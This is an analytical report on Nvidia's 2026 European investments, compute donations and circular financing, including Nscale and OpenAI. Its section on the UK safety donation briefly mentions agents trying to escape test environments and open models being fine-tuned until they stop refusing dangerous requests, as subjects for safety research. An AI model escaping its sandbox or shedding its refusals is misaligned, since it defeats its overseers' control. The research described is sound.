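Hiverge, which former Google DeepMind researchers started in Cambridge, automates the search for better algorithms. Systems of this kind get an AI model to write many versions of a program, test them, and ask the model to improve on the best ones. This works well when a computer can score each version, for example by how long it takes to run. One use is making AI training faster. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, invested in Hiverge's first funding round.

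Boltz builds AI models for discovering drugs and has a partnership with the drug maker Pfizer. Its founders released Boltz-1, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them, and Boltz-2, which also estimates how tightly a possible drug will bind to its target. BoltzGen designs new molecules that should bind to a target. All three models are open. Training them and running them on millions of candidate molecules both take GPUs.

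Prima Mente also trains models on biological data, focusing on brain diseases such as Alzheimer's. Among other methods, it studies chemical marks on DNA that help determine which genes a cell uses and can change with disease. Dying cells release fragments of their DNA into the blood, so a model that recognises these marks might detect brain damage from a blood sample.

Butcher presents the five stakes as building on the £2 billion that Nvidia pledged to British startups in September 2025, alongside the venture capital firms Accel, Air Street Capital, Balderton Capital, Hoxton Ventures and Phoenix Court. Butcher lists none of these firms among the earlier backers of Riverlane, Foresight, Boltz and Hiverge. Nvidia may still be using the pledged money, but it does not seem to have simply picked companies from its partners' portfolios.

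### The four German companies

Nvidia announced the German stakes around the Invest in Germany Summit in Berlin. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达百亿美元投资落子德国* (2026) describes what each company does.

Agile Robots makes AI-controlled robots for manufacturing, logistics and healthcare. In the Berlin keynote, a day after the news of the stake, Huang presented the Agile One SN, a humanoid robot that the company had developed with Nvidia. Trend.at reports that it is about 1.4 metres tall, weighs 43 kilograms and is mainly for research laboratories. Nvidia wants to sell robot developers a system in which the mechanics, sensors and software already work together, so that developers can start training it for particular jobs straight away.

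Reflex Aerospace designs and builds satellites. The German defence publication Hartpunkt describes it as a maker of high-performance satellite platforms, the parts of satellites that supply power, steering and communications to the cameras or other instruments on board. A satellite that can analyse its own pictures with AI can send down only the useful ones, which saves time and scarce radio capacity. Nvidia sells small computers for this purpose. Ives cites Altair-1, another company's satellite, which reached orbit in October carrying an Nvidia Jetson module running Mistral's models. It is unclear whether Reflex will use the same hardware.

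Avelios Medical makes AI-driven software for running hospitals, and Mirelo develops AI models that generate video and audio, including sound effects to match silent footage. Mirelo could use a lot of GPU time to train its models, and Avelios could use a lot to run AI tools for hospital staff. Neither stake came with a joint product comparable to the Agile robot.

### Where Boltz and the others are based

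Huang presented the stakes as investments in Europe, which is straightforward for most of the companies but less so for Boltz. Nvidia called it "a London-based AI startup founded by MIT researchers", but Butcher found that every funding database and the company's own launch coverage place it in Boston, where it grew out of an MIT research centre. Butcher therefore counts only four of the five London investments as British.

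Both descriptions could be accurate at different times. Boltz launched publicly only in January 2026, and a young company can move before databases record it. If its founders now run it from London, Nvidia's description is fair. But Boltz launched as a public benefit corporation, an American legal form for businesses that commit to a social purpose as well as profit, and the three firms that led its first funding round are American. Unless Boltz has reorganised, Nvidia is probably buying shares in an American company with a London office.

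Genesis AI is also partly American. Le Monde Informatique calls it Franco-American and describes the four companies in the Paris group as French "or established in France", which many headlines shortened to "French". Foresight has its headquarters in London but does a significant part of its research and engineering in Tel Aviv.

Where a startup spends the money matters more than where it has its headquarters. A French or British government that welcomes these deals presumably wants research jobs, tax revenue and expertise to stay in the country. Boltz, though legally American, could provide all of these in London, while a company registered there could hire most of its engineers elsewhere. Nvidia has not published any conditions on where the startups must spend its investment.

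Nvidia's description of Boltz as "London-based" looks generous. But even if neither Boltz nor Genesis AI counts as European, 11 of the 13 named companies are based in Europe, including Doctolib, which is probably the most valuable.

### Do the choices follow Nvidia's interests?

Butcher argues that the companies all "fit very conveniently into Nvidia's wider strategy", so Europeans should not mistake the tour for generosity. Foresight helps customers build data centres faster, and Nvidia sells the most expensive equipment that goes into them. Riverlane brings GPUs into quantum computing. Hiverge improves AI training, while Boltz and Prima Mente train models for biology, and all of that work needs computing power. Butcher adds that American export controls have restricted Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China, so the company has to encourage demand elsewhere.

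Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research company IDC quoted by 金融界. European startups will not fill that gap by themselves, since even Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 GPUs. The lost sales in China therefore better explain why Nvidia wants more customers in Europe than why it chose these 14 companies.

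The rest of the argument would apply to almost any AI company. Nearly all of them train or run models, and most use Nvidia's GPUs to do it. If needing GPUs is enough to make a startup strategic, Butcher would have been right even if Nvidia had chosen European AI companies at random.

A stricter test is whether a company's success would help Nvidia sell more to others. Foresight passes easily because faster construction lets all its customers install chips sooner. Agile Robots and Genesis AI also pass, since cheap and capable robots would create a large new market for chips, simulation software and training. Riverlane passes because, although no one yet knows which type of quantum computer will work best, Nvidia can profit from any of them if they all need GPUs alongside. Nvidia's earlier French holding, Alice & Bob, fits the same plan. Ives reports that the company has adopted NVQLink, Nvidia's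 system for connecting GPUs to quantum processors.

Hiverge is an odd fit on this test, because an algorithm that makes training twice as fast halves the GPU-hours needed to train the same model, which could reduce demand for Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia may expect customers to use the savings to train larger models, as they usually have so far. It could also use such algorithms to make its own software faster, and so make its chips more attractive than Google's or Amazon's.

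Doctolib only partly passes. It plans to train its models with Nvidia's technology, so it is a real customer, and if its assistants work well, other healthcare companies may want to copy them. But its spending on chips does little to explain the stake. If each of the 14 startups spent $20 million a year on Nvidia hardware, a high estimate for several of them, the total would be $280 million, or about 0.06% of Nvidia's annual sales at the current rate of nearly $116 billion a quarter. The question of how much invested money returns through chip purchases matters more for the cloud companies Nvidia funds than for these startups.

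Nvidia had simpler reasons to want a stake in Doctolib. Doctolib's valuation was well below its 2022 peak, so Nvidia may just have thought the shares were cheap. Millions of French patients also know the company, which made the investment ideal to announce on the day Huang met Macron. A little-known maker of network equipment might have been more useful to Nvidia's engineers, but investing in one would have drawn less press coverage.

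Pigment is the strongest counterexample to Butcher's argument. Business forecasting was a software market long before large AI models, and much of the software can run on ordinary processors. Pigment's AI features need some GPU capacity, but so do those of almost every other business-software company. Pigment could still serve Nvidia's interests, because demand for chips depends on ordinary businesses finding AI worth paying for, and Pigment could help persuade them. Le Monde Informatique describes Nvidia's stakes similarly, as support for practical uses of AI in fields from healthcare to business software, and reports that Nvidia also wants more companies to adopt its computing technology.

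That makes Nvidia's strategy broad enough to include Pigment, but also nearly any other AI company in Europe. Butcher is right that the investments were not gifts, and Nvidia never really hid its commercial purpose, despite Huang's remarks on stage. But the claim that each choice follows a specific plan is convincing for only some of the 13 companies, above all Foresight, Riverlane and Agile Robots. For Pigment, and perhaps Doctolib, the prospect of an ordinary profit on the shares explains the purchase at least as well.

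### The overlap with Britain's Sovereign AI Fund

Butcher also points out that Nvidia and the British government are increasingly backing the same companies. Prima Mente and Ineffable Intelligence were both in the first group that the government chose for its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which is meant to help British AI companies grow. David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable to develop AI that learns by trial and error. Nvidia owned part of Ineffable before the October tour and is working with it on computing infrastructure for this kind of learning.

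Butcher thinks this suits everyone, because an investment from the world's most valuable chip company makes the government's choices look wise, and Nvidia gets its technology into companies that British taxpayers are already committed to supporting. Riverlane supports the argument slightly more than Butcher claims, because its earlier backers include the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, another government fund, which invests in technology with both military and civilian uses. So at least two of the five companies Huang announced in London already had British state support.

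Nvidia and the government may have made overlapping choices without coordinating. Britain has a limited number of young companies that train ambitious AI models or build quantum technology, so two large investors looking for the best of them will sometimes choose the same ones. The government chose Prima Mente before Nvidia did, so Nvidia's October stake cannot have been the reason for the government's decision. Nvidia may have followed the government to win goodwill, or may have relied on the government's checks as one sign of quality among others. It may also have decided without considering the fund.

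There are also signs of the same closeness in Germany, where Nvidia signed a declaration of intent with the economics ministry at the summit where it announced its four German stakes. 华尔街见闻 reports that the two agreed to cooperate on "physical AI", meaning AI for robots, machines and cars, but disclosed no detailed terms. Agile Robots fits that agreement closely, but Mirelo's sound effects are unrelated to it, which suggests that Nvidia was not choosing companies purely to please its hosts.

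## Help without a share purchase: the Stockholm hub and British research computing

On the same tour, Nvidia promised an AI hub for startups in Stockholm and $250 million of computing time for British safety researchers, neither of which it presented as a share purchase. This is help in kind, meaning that the recipient gets goods or services instead of money, much like a shop voucher. A £50 voucher cannot be spent on rent, and it costs the shop less than £50 to honour because the shop bought its stock at wholesale prices.

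A university that accepts donated computing time gives up no ownership, whereas Doctolib's existing shareholders will own a smaller percentage of the company if Nvidia buys new shares. The GPUs belong to the cloud company that runs them, so when the donation ends, the researchers keep only the work they have done.

The stated value of a donation is also less reliable than the price of a share. In a share sale, the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one, so the price they agree on is evidence of what the share is worth. A donor wants to announce a large gift, and the recipient has little reason to dispute the figure.

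Computing time is less flexible than cash. A laboratory given $1 million of computing time can't use it to hire a PhD student. That matters less if the laboratory would have spent cash on GPUs anyway, but a group that is short of people may struggle to use all the computing time it gets.

### The Stockholm hub

Huang visited Stockholm on Thursday 15 October, according to Dagens PS's *Miljarddator i bruk* (2026), a story from the Swedish news agency TT. That afternoon, Euronews' *Nvidia to open Stockholm AI hub for start-ups* (2026) reported that Nvidia and a Klarna co-founder's foundation were launching a hub for startups working on health and climate problems.

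The description fits Norrsken, the foundation that Niklas Adalberth set up in 2016 after leaving Klarna. Norrsken runs shared offices, including a large one in Stockholm, for startups with a social or environmental purpose, and a related venture capital firm buys shares in such companies. Norrsken would bring a building, a network of founders and some experience in choosing between startups, while Nvidia would bring technical knowledge.

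Selected Swedish startups and Nvidia staff will work in the same building, next to a biotechnology demonstration laboratory. Euronews' headline and summary describe all of this as still to come, so the hub was a plan when Huang visited. They give no opening date, budget or selection rules, and mention no payment to the startups or shares in return.

The Nvidia staff could be worth more to a startup than the desks. Programs often leave a GPU idle while it waits for data from memory or from an ordinary processor, and few young companies have the skills to fix this. Suppose a climate startup spends $1 million a year on computing and its GPUs do useful work only 30% of the time. If an Nvidia engineer helps raise that to 60%, the same work takes half as many GPU-hours and the company saves $500,000 a year. The engineer would probably use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so the startup would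 have to rewrite some of its code to use another company's chips later.

The biotechnology laboratory is harder to assess. In AI drug discovery, a model proposes molecules, chemists make and test some of them, and the developers use the results to train the model further. The laboratory work is usually the slow part, and bench space is expensive, so the laboratory could be the hub's most valuable feature if startups can run real experiments there. But "demonstration" sounds more like a room for showing visitors how the equipment works, which would be much less useful to startups.

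The hub counts as help in kind only if it takes no shares. Many programmes for young companies take shares, often in exchange for a small investment, office space and advice. If a hub took 5% of a startup that later became worth €100 million, the founders would have given up shares worth up to €5 million for their place.

AI Gothenburg, a Swedish hub that Nvidia already supports, works differently. It takes no equity, chooses its own companies and negotiates better terms for them on computing power and AI tools, according to Invest in Gothenburg, which promotes the region to foreign businesses. Nvidia is a technology partner there, alongside the Swedish firms Aixia and Qamcom. The Gothenburg hub has different organisers, so its rules are not evidence of what Nvidia and the foundation will do in Stockholm.

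### Sferical One, which its users own

Huang unveiled a supercomputer, Sferical One, in Stockholm on the same day, but it is a separate project. It belongs to the drug maker AstraZeneca, the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson, the defence company Saab, the bank SEB and Wallenberg Investments. The bearing manufacturer SKF is a "strategic partner". Dagens PS calls it the Wallenberg sphere's computer, after the family whose foundations and holding companies own large stakes in these businesses.

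The companies had announced the project 17 months earlier, on 24 May 2025, in Wallenberg Investments' *Swedish Business Consortium to build AI Factory with NVIDIA* (2025), and the machine had been running since late summer 2026, so "unveiled" slightly exaggerates how new it was.

It consists of 16 Nvidia GB300 NVL72 racks, each a cabinet of 72 GPUs, for a total of 1,152 GPUs. Large AI models do not fit on a single GPU, so fast links inside each rack let the GPUs exchange data almost as if they were one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least four GPUs, and answering many users at once takes more.

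Sferical One is medium-sized by the standards of AI developers, with less than a third as many GPUs as Mistral used to train Large 4, so its owners are unlikely to use it to build a rival to the leading models. But it is big enough to run existing open-weight models and train them further on a company's own data. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA CEO and Sweden's Technology Leaders Discuss Compute's Next Chapter* (2026) mentions this use, with Nvidia's Nemotron models.

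The owners have very different plans for it. AstraZeneca wants to develop new and more personalised drugs, SEB hopes to improve its relations with customers, and Saab talks about predicting the future in certain scenarios. All three have data they would hesitate to send to a foreign cloud company. Jenny Nordlöw, who runs the operating company Sferical AI, told TT that the computer is in Sweden and the data stays there, so the companies can use the computer for very sensitive material.

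DIGITIMES writes more broadly that Sferical One will serve "researchers in Sweden and the Nordics". That could mean university scientists or only the owners' research staff. The article comes with Nvidia's photographs and reads like company publicity, so it is weak evidence that outsiders will get access. It is also unclear whether startups at the Stockholm hub will be able to use the machine.

Dagens PS puts the estimated cost at more than 1 billion kronor, a little over $100 million, which the owners presumably paid. In the 2025 announcement, AstraZeneca, Ericsson, Saab and SEB said they would build the system in partnership with Wallenberg Investments, and that a joint company would operate it. It is not clear how they divided the cost or whether Nvidia gave them a discount. On these facts, Sferical One is a deployment rather than an Nvidia investment. Nvidia's own contribution in 2025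 was a promise to open an AI technology centre in Sweden for joint research and training.

### The publicly funded Sweden AI Factory

A third Swedish announcement came on 15 October, when Sweden AI Factory, a public computing service, said it would work with Nvidia to help startups and smaller companies adopt AI. Evertiq's *Nvidia ska hjälpa svenska småföretag att utveckla AI* (2026) reports that the two will run an accelerator programme to help companies move from early AI trials to tools they can use in their business.

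In the European Union's programme, an AI Factory is a publicly funded centre that combines a supercomputer with expert advice, though Huang uses the term more loosely. The Swedish one is among 19 in Europe and is funded by Sweden and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which European countries buy supercomputers together. It gives startups, smaller companies, academics and public bodies free access to its computers, according to RISE's *Sweden AI Factory and NVIDIA Collaborate to Shape the Future of Swedish AI*. RISE, a state-owned research institute, leads the consortium behind it together with Sweden's national organisation for academic supercomputing.

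Companies in the new programme may therefore get free computing under Nvidia's name from a service that taxpayers fund. Nvidia contributes expertise and support for startups.

| Swedish project | Who is behind it | What users get | Nvidia's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm hub | Nvidia and a Klarna co-founder's foundation | Places for selected startups, next to a biotechnology demonstration laboratory | Staff on site |
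| Sferical One | AstraZeneca, Ericsson, Saab, SEB and Wallenberg Investments | Time on 1,152 GPUs | Supplier |
| Sweden AI Factory | Publicly funded consortium | Free supercomputing and advice | Partner in an accelerator programme |
| AI Gothenburg | Regional, academic and business partners | Better terms on computing and AI tools | Technology partner |

### The promise to British researchers

The British donation has a stated value and named recipients, but much of it was still undecided when Huang announced it. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reported on the morning of 14 October that no part of it was under contract. Nvidia still had to choose the providers, decide on the technical design and agree commercial terms.

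Nvidia will provide the $50 million of computing a year through its "cloud partners" in Britain, companies that rent out Nvidia GPUs. Researchers will log in remotely to computers in Britain. Most of the computing time will go to the wider British safety research community. Some will go to BOLD at the University of Oxford, SOFAIR at University College London (UCL) and Imperial College London, where the work will cover safety engineering and robotics. Dina gives no percentages for the three universities.

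trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), from the news agency APA, says in its summary that Nvidia is also supporting the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The institute is not one of the three recipients that Dina names, but it could easily belong to the wider community.

On 22 October, Imperial's student newspaper still described the plan in similar terms. In *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, Carrillo (2026) wrote of $50 million a year through Nvidia's British cloud partners. Carrillo dates the announcement to 15 October, which must be a day late, since Dina and APA both reported it on the 14th. No signed contract appears to have become public by 22 October.

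The research will cover secure agents, the security of open models, and ways to reduce threats. It will use two Nvidia products, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell is a runtime, the software environment in which an agent operates. A secure runtime can stop an agent from opening certain files or contacting certain websites. Sentry is a reference design, a blueprint that other developers can copy.

Open models need security research of their own because a developer can't take one back after people have downloaded it. Someone can train a downloaded model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. To find out how easily this happens, researchers have to try it on many models, which takes a lot of GPU time.

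Dina contrasts the British promise with one that Nvidia made to American science five days earlier, of $1 billion over five years for universities, quantum computing and government cloud providers. Britain did quite well by comparison. The American sum is four times as large, but the United States has about five times Britain's population, and the British money is for a much narrower field.

Dina also writes that Nvidia's competitor AMD "got there first", because at London Tech Week in June 2026 AMD pledged up to £2 billion to Britain over five years, including direct stakes in startups. This is a bit unfair to Nvidia, which had pledged £2 billion to British startups nine months earlier.

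### How many GPUs $50 million a year would rent

A year has 8,760 hours. At a rental price of $4 per GPU-hour, $50 million would pay for 12.5 million GPU-hours, enough to keep

$50{,}000{,}000 / (4 \times 8{,}760) \approx 1{,}427$

The computing time is equivalent to running about a quarter more GPUs than Sferical One has for a full year. That number of GPUs is also about a quarter of the 5,448 in Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, which uses an older generation of Nvidia chips.

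The $4 is an assumption, since Nvidia has not explained how it valued the donation, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours a year | GPUs running all year |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 25 million | 2,854 |
| $3 | 16.7 million | 1,903 |
| $4 | 12.5 million | 1,427 |
| $8 | 6.25 million | 713 |

As a rough check, Sferical One's cost works out at about $90,000 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rest of the system. That is about $2 an hour over five years of constant use. A cloud company can't expect to rent out every hour, and if it rents out only 70% of them, the hardware costs it about $2.90 per hour sold. The price must also cover electricity, staff, loan interest and profit, so $4 an hour is a reasonable guess for Nvidia's newest chips. Older ones should cost less but also do less work per hour.

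For safety researchers, 12.5 million GPU-hours a year is a lot. Suppose a team wants to show that an agent tries to escape from its test environment in fewer than one run in 10,000. A few hundred clean runs would prove very little, because such a rare event would probably not show up in them. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no escapes in 30,000 runs would be

$(1 - 0.0001)^{30{,}000} \approx 5\%.$

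The team therefore needs about 30,000 runs without an escape to be reasonably confident. If each run took four GPU-hours, the test would use 120,000 GPU-hours, worth $480,000 at $4 each. The donation could pay for about 100 such tests a year, while few university groups could afford even one from an ordinary research grant.

The year's allowance is small for training a large model from scratch. The 4,000 GPUs that Mistral used for Large 4 would use it up in about 130 days. British researchers will mostly have to study models that other people have trained, and only those they can download. OpenAI and Anthropic do not let outsiders download their leading models, so GPU time is little help in studying those directly.

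### What the donation might cost Nvidia

Dina notes that Nvidia has "valued" the donation at $250 million, which may not be what Nvidia pays for it. If it pays less, the most likely reason is a bulk discount. Cloud companies publish a list price for customers who rent a few GPUs for a few hours, but they charge much less per hour to customers who commit to renting thousands for years. If Nvidia valued the time at a list price of $4 per GPU-hour and paid its partners $2.50, the donation would cost it about $156 million.

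A partner with idle GPUs might accept even less. It has already paid for the hardware, so the main extra cost of letting a researcher use it is electricity. A recent Nvidia GPU and its share of the surrounding equipment use about two kilowatts, which costs around 20 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Any price above that is better for the partner than leaving the GPU unused. Nvidia would also get some money back if its partners bought new chips to supply the researchers.

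Prices could also change a lot over five years. Nvidia's H100 chip often rented for around $8 an hour when it was scarce in 2023, and for less than $3 two years later. If Nvidia has promised $50 million a year at each year's market prices, researchers get more hours when prices fall. If the price started at $4 an hour and fell by 20% a year, it would be about $1.64 in the fifth year, and the donation would buy roughly 103 million GPU-hours in total instead of 62.5 million. If Nvidia has fixed the number of hours at today's price, researchers get only the 62.5 million, and the donation becomes cheaper for Nvidia each year that prices fall. Rental prices can also rise when demand is high, and then a fixed number of hours would be better for researchers.

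A researcher who would otherwise have paid $4 an hour for computing still saves that amount, whatever the donation cost Nvidia. But the $250 million is best read as an estimate of what the computing would cost the universities, and Nvidia's own cost is probably lower.

### Whether a chip seller's money could bias safety research

Nvidia has a financial interest in what safety researchers find. It sells the hardware that AI agents run on, and it has committed $30 billion to OpenAI, whose agents are among those that researchers most want to test. If British scientists concluded that companies should deploy fewer agents, or that governments should limit how much computing power a developer can use, Nvidia could lose sales.

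A decent reply to this worry is that Nvidia has a commercial reason to care about safety, because companies that fear their agents will leak data or break into other people's systems will buy fewer of them. Huang said in London that AI's capabilities and safety must advance together. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Nvidia's support would help make future AI safe and keep it in humanity's interest, trend.at reported.

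The reply is convincing for research that makes agents safer to sell, but much less so for research into whether some systems are too dangerous to build or how governments could track large stocks of chips. The topics Nvidia listed are all of the first kind. They are important, and researchers would study them without Nvidia, but they match Huang's view that safety comes from better technology, not regulation.

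The donation seems more likely to influence which questions researchers ask than to make them falsify their answers. A PhD student who can get thousands of free GPU-hours to test a secure runtime, but none to study chip regulation, may sensibly choose the runtime without anyone pressuring them. The effect could be large because the field is small. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, started in 2025 with about £15 million, less than half of what Nvidia is promising each year.

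Researchers who test OpenShell and Sentry may find flaws that Nvidia can then fix, which would make everyone who uses the products safer but also give Nvidia free expert testing. If the computing time went only to people who used Nvidia's tools, rival designs would get less attention even if they were better.

British universities depended on Nvidia before October, and the Isambard-AI supercomputer runs on its chips. But the public paid for Isambard-AI, and Nvidia can't take it away from a scientist who publishes something embarrassing. A donation made year by year is easier to stop, and researchers who hope for its renewal may be more careful about what they publish.

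Much of this depends on terms that Nvidia had not yet agreed in October. An independent panel could decide who gets the computing time. The contract could guarantee all five years, let researchers use any software they like and give Nvidia no right to see results before publication. Those protections would make the donation much like any other research grant. Without them, Nvidia could favour projects that suited it, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell.

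## Whether the money returns to Nvidia

Critics of Nvidia's share purchases accuse it of circular financing, in which a supplier funds companies that then buy its products. During Huang's European tour, Nolan applied the idea to the investments there and thought much of the money would probably return to Nvidia, because some startups would buy GPUs and others would rent them from data-centre companies that buy a lot of Nvidia chips.

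### Credit, venture investing and guarantees

Suppliers have long helped their customers to pay. In ordinary vendor credit, a tractor maker lets a farmer pay over five years. The farmer owes a fixed sum, and the debt appears in the tractor maker's accounts. The supplier can still lose heavily, as the American equipment maker Lucent did after lending young telephone companies money to buy its products in the late 1990s. Many of those companies went bankrupt.

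Ordinary corporate venture investors need not sell anything to the companies they fund. A drug company might buy shares in a small biotechnology firm because it hopes for a profit or an early look at the research.

A loan guarantor pays nothing up front but promises to pay the lender if the borrower can't. This lets a weak borrower get a larger or cheaper loan.

Any of these can become circular if the recipient spends the money on the supplier's products. Critics worry most about share purchases because the supplier records the investment and the sale separately. Suppose Nvidia pays $100 million for shares in a company, which spends all of it on Nvidia chips that cost $30 million to make. Nvidia reports $100 million of revenue and $70 million of profit. The share purchase isn't an expense, because Nvidia has exchanged cash for an asset of the same value.

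If the shares later become worthless, the $100 million loss wipes out the $70 million profit, and Nvidia has in effect given away chips that cost it $30 million. But the loss may come years after investors have credited Nvidia with the sales growth. Accounting rules block the simplest version of this, because a supplier that pays a customer must normally deduct the payment from revenue unless it gets something of equal value in return. Shares bought at a fair price meet that requirement, though a fair price is hard to determine for a young private company.

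### From share purchase to chip sale

For a startup that rents its computing, the money takes four steps:

1. Nvidia pays the startup for new shares. Buying existing ones would stop the circle here.
2. The startup spends part of the cash on renting GPUs and the rest on salaries, offices and everything else.
3. The cloud company uses the rent to pay for electricity, staff, interest and GPUs. It has often bought the GPUs already with borrowed money, so the rent repays that loan and helps it borrow for the next order.
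4. Nvidia sells the chips, often to a server maker that supplies the cloud company, and books the revenue.

Nobody outside these companies can trace a particular euro from Nvidia's investments back to its revenue. Nvidia reports revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters, and in the quarter to 26 July 2026 only $1.3 billion of $96.2 billion came from outside the United States, Taiwan and China. European companies surely use more Nvidia hardware than that figure reflects, because they get much of it through American and Taiwanese firms.

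A rough estimate is still possible. If *I* is the investment, *c* the share that the startup spends on compute, and *n* the share of that spending that reaches Nvidia, the revenue that returns is

$R = I \times c \times n.$

With an investment of $100 million and both shares at one half,

$100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 25$ million dollars.

Both halves are assumptions. The first would suit a company that trains its own models. The second is plausible if a cloud company charges $4 per GPU-hour, spends $2.90 of that on hardware, and pays 70% of the hardware cost to Nvidia, which would then receive about $2 of the $4.

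In the July quarter, Nvidia's computing and networking division kept about 71 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, before share-based pay and some other costs. At that rate, $25 million of revenue would yield about $18 million of profit. Nvidia would therefore be risking $100 million to earn $18 million from chips, and it would lose money unless the shares kept at least $82 million of their value. This is a pretty poor way to raise sales, so Nvidia must also expect the shares to do well or the startup to become a much larger customer with other people's money.

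The formula also counts purchases that the startup would have made anyway. Multiplying by *a*, the share of the purchases that happen only because Nvidia invested, removes them. If *a* is 20%, only $5 million of the $25 million of revenue is new business. A popular startup could have raised the same money from a venture capital firm and rented the same GPUs, so its *a* may be close to zero. *a* is higher if Nvidia's investment stops the startup from switching to Google's or Amazon's chips, which Nolan thinks is part of the purpose.

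Even new orders from startups that Nvidia has funded may not raise its total sales while its chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every GPU it makes, it can't sell a chip to one of these startups without having one fewer to sell to other customers. Circular financing would inflate revenue much more in a slump, when Nvidia would have unsold chips.

### Nscale, the strong case

Nscale, the British neocloud, fits the critics' description far better than most of the October startups. It buys GPUs itself, so the money reaches Nvidia more directly, and it can borrow on top of what Nvidia provides.

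In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* that Nscale was seeking $3.5 billion from Nvidia and the investment firm Third Point before listing its shares. That month Nscale agreed to a little over $3 billion in convertible financing, which usually begins as something like a loan and can later turn into shares. Nscale's first prospectus disclosed $1 billion from Nvidia. Dina (2026) reported in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, which describes the amended prospectus filed on 12 November, that the true commitment was $2 billion.

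This also helps explain Huang's European total of $8 billion. The $2 billion falls within the year before the Paris event, so if he counted it, outsiders can now trace nearly $6 billion of the total, up from nearly $4 billion.

Nscale is growing quickly and losing a lot of money. It expected revenue of $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026, up from $21.3 million a year earlier, and a net loss of $1.69 billion. About $167 million of the revenue came in the third quarter. At that pace, the $35 billion valuation it was hoping for would be more than 50 times its annual revenue. Its debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September, though this may include some of the convertible financing.

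Borrowing changes the arithmetic. Suppose Nscale borrows $3 from other lenders for every $1 it gets from Nvidia, spends 80% of the total on computing equipment, and 70% of that reaches Nvidia. Nvidia's $2 billion then leads to sales of

$2 \times (1 + 3) \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 4.5$ billion dollars.

Nvidia would get back more than twice what it put in, because lenders would supply most of the money. The next table applies the same method to a $100 million investment in different types of company. All the percentages are assumptions.

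| Recipient | Borrowed on top | Share spent on compute or equipment | Share of that reaching Nvidia | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup that trains its own models | None | 50% | 50% | $25 million |
| Software company such as Doctolib | None | 10% | 50% | $5 million |
| Neocloud such as Nscale | $300 million | 80% | 70% | $224 million |

Huang joked that Nscale was a "zero" before he invested, and that remark is about the best evidence critics have that Nscale's spending depends on Nvidia. If he was right, Nscale would have bought hardly any GPUs without Nvidia, and nearly all its orders are new business for Nvidia.

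Nscale's customers are the main evidence on the other side. Nscale had $105.8 billion of signed contracts by mid-November, although only $6.4 billion were active. Its largest customer is Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, with a deal worth up to about $44.6 billion. The campus for Anthropic alone needs at least $30 billion more, so even all of Nvidia's $2 billion would cover only a small part of the cost. Lenders would have to provide most of the rest, and Anthropic's rent would have to repay them.

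Without Nscale, Anthropic would probably have rented the computing elsewhere. But Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips on a large scale, so Nvidia gains more from steering it towards an Nvidia-only cloud than it would from steering a customer with no alternative. Nvidia may end up owning shares in both Nscale and Anthropic. Dina noted on the day of the Paris event that Nvidia was reportedly considering an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic's stock-market listing.

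The financing does not guarantee Nscale any chips. Nscale warned investors in its prospectus that Nvidia has no obligation to give it priority, good prices or early access to new products.

### Doctolib and Pigment, the weak case

Doctolib and Pigment sell software and spend most of their money on staff. If Doctolib spent 10% of Nvidia's investment on compute and half of that reached Nvidia, a $100 million investment would return $5 million. Doctolib was already developing AI assistants, so perhaps only $1 million would be new business. Pigment's forecasting software needs less GPU time, so the return from Pigment could be lower.

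Nvidia could have got the same sales far more cheaply by offering Doctolib a discount on its first year of computing.

### How Nvidia could lose twice

Critics, as Nolan presents their argument, say the arrangement works while demand for AI keeps rising, but that in a downturn Nvidia could lose both as a supplier and as a shareholder. For example, if Nvidia held $1 billion of shares in a neocloud that bought $2 billion of its chips a year, and the neocloud failed, Nvidia would lose the $1 billion and about $1.4 billion of annual operating profit.

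"Twice" may be too low. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of data-centre lease payments for some of its neocloud partners. The partners have set aside $712 million to cover part of the risk. Nvidia has promised another $36 billion to cloud companies under a business model introduced in the July quarter. A cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to rent the capacity, typically for six years. The cloud company can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more, which reduces what Nvidia owes. When demand is strong, Nvidia might pay very little and even share in the cloud company's revenue, but in a slump it could have to pay for a lot of idle capacity while its own sales were falling.

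The Federal Reserve described a similar risk in its November financial stability report, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). The Fed found that GPU makers often guarantee the future resale value of chips that customers have pledged to lenders. Chip designers and hyperscalers also often buy shares in the same customers, creating what the report calls "circular financing". The Fed concluded that these large companies could lose far more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

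### The guarantee for OpenAI's data centre

Nvidia's largest guarantee, for OpenAI, followed two earlier plans to fund the company. In September 2025 the companies signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's infrastructure. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) recounts that by February 2026 Huang was calling that sum "never a commitment". That month Nvidia instead committed $30 billion to buy OpenAI shares.

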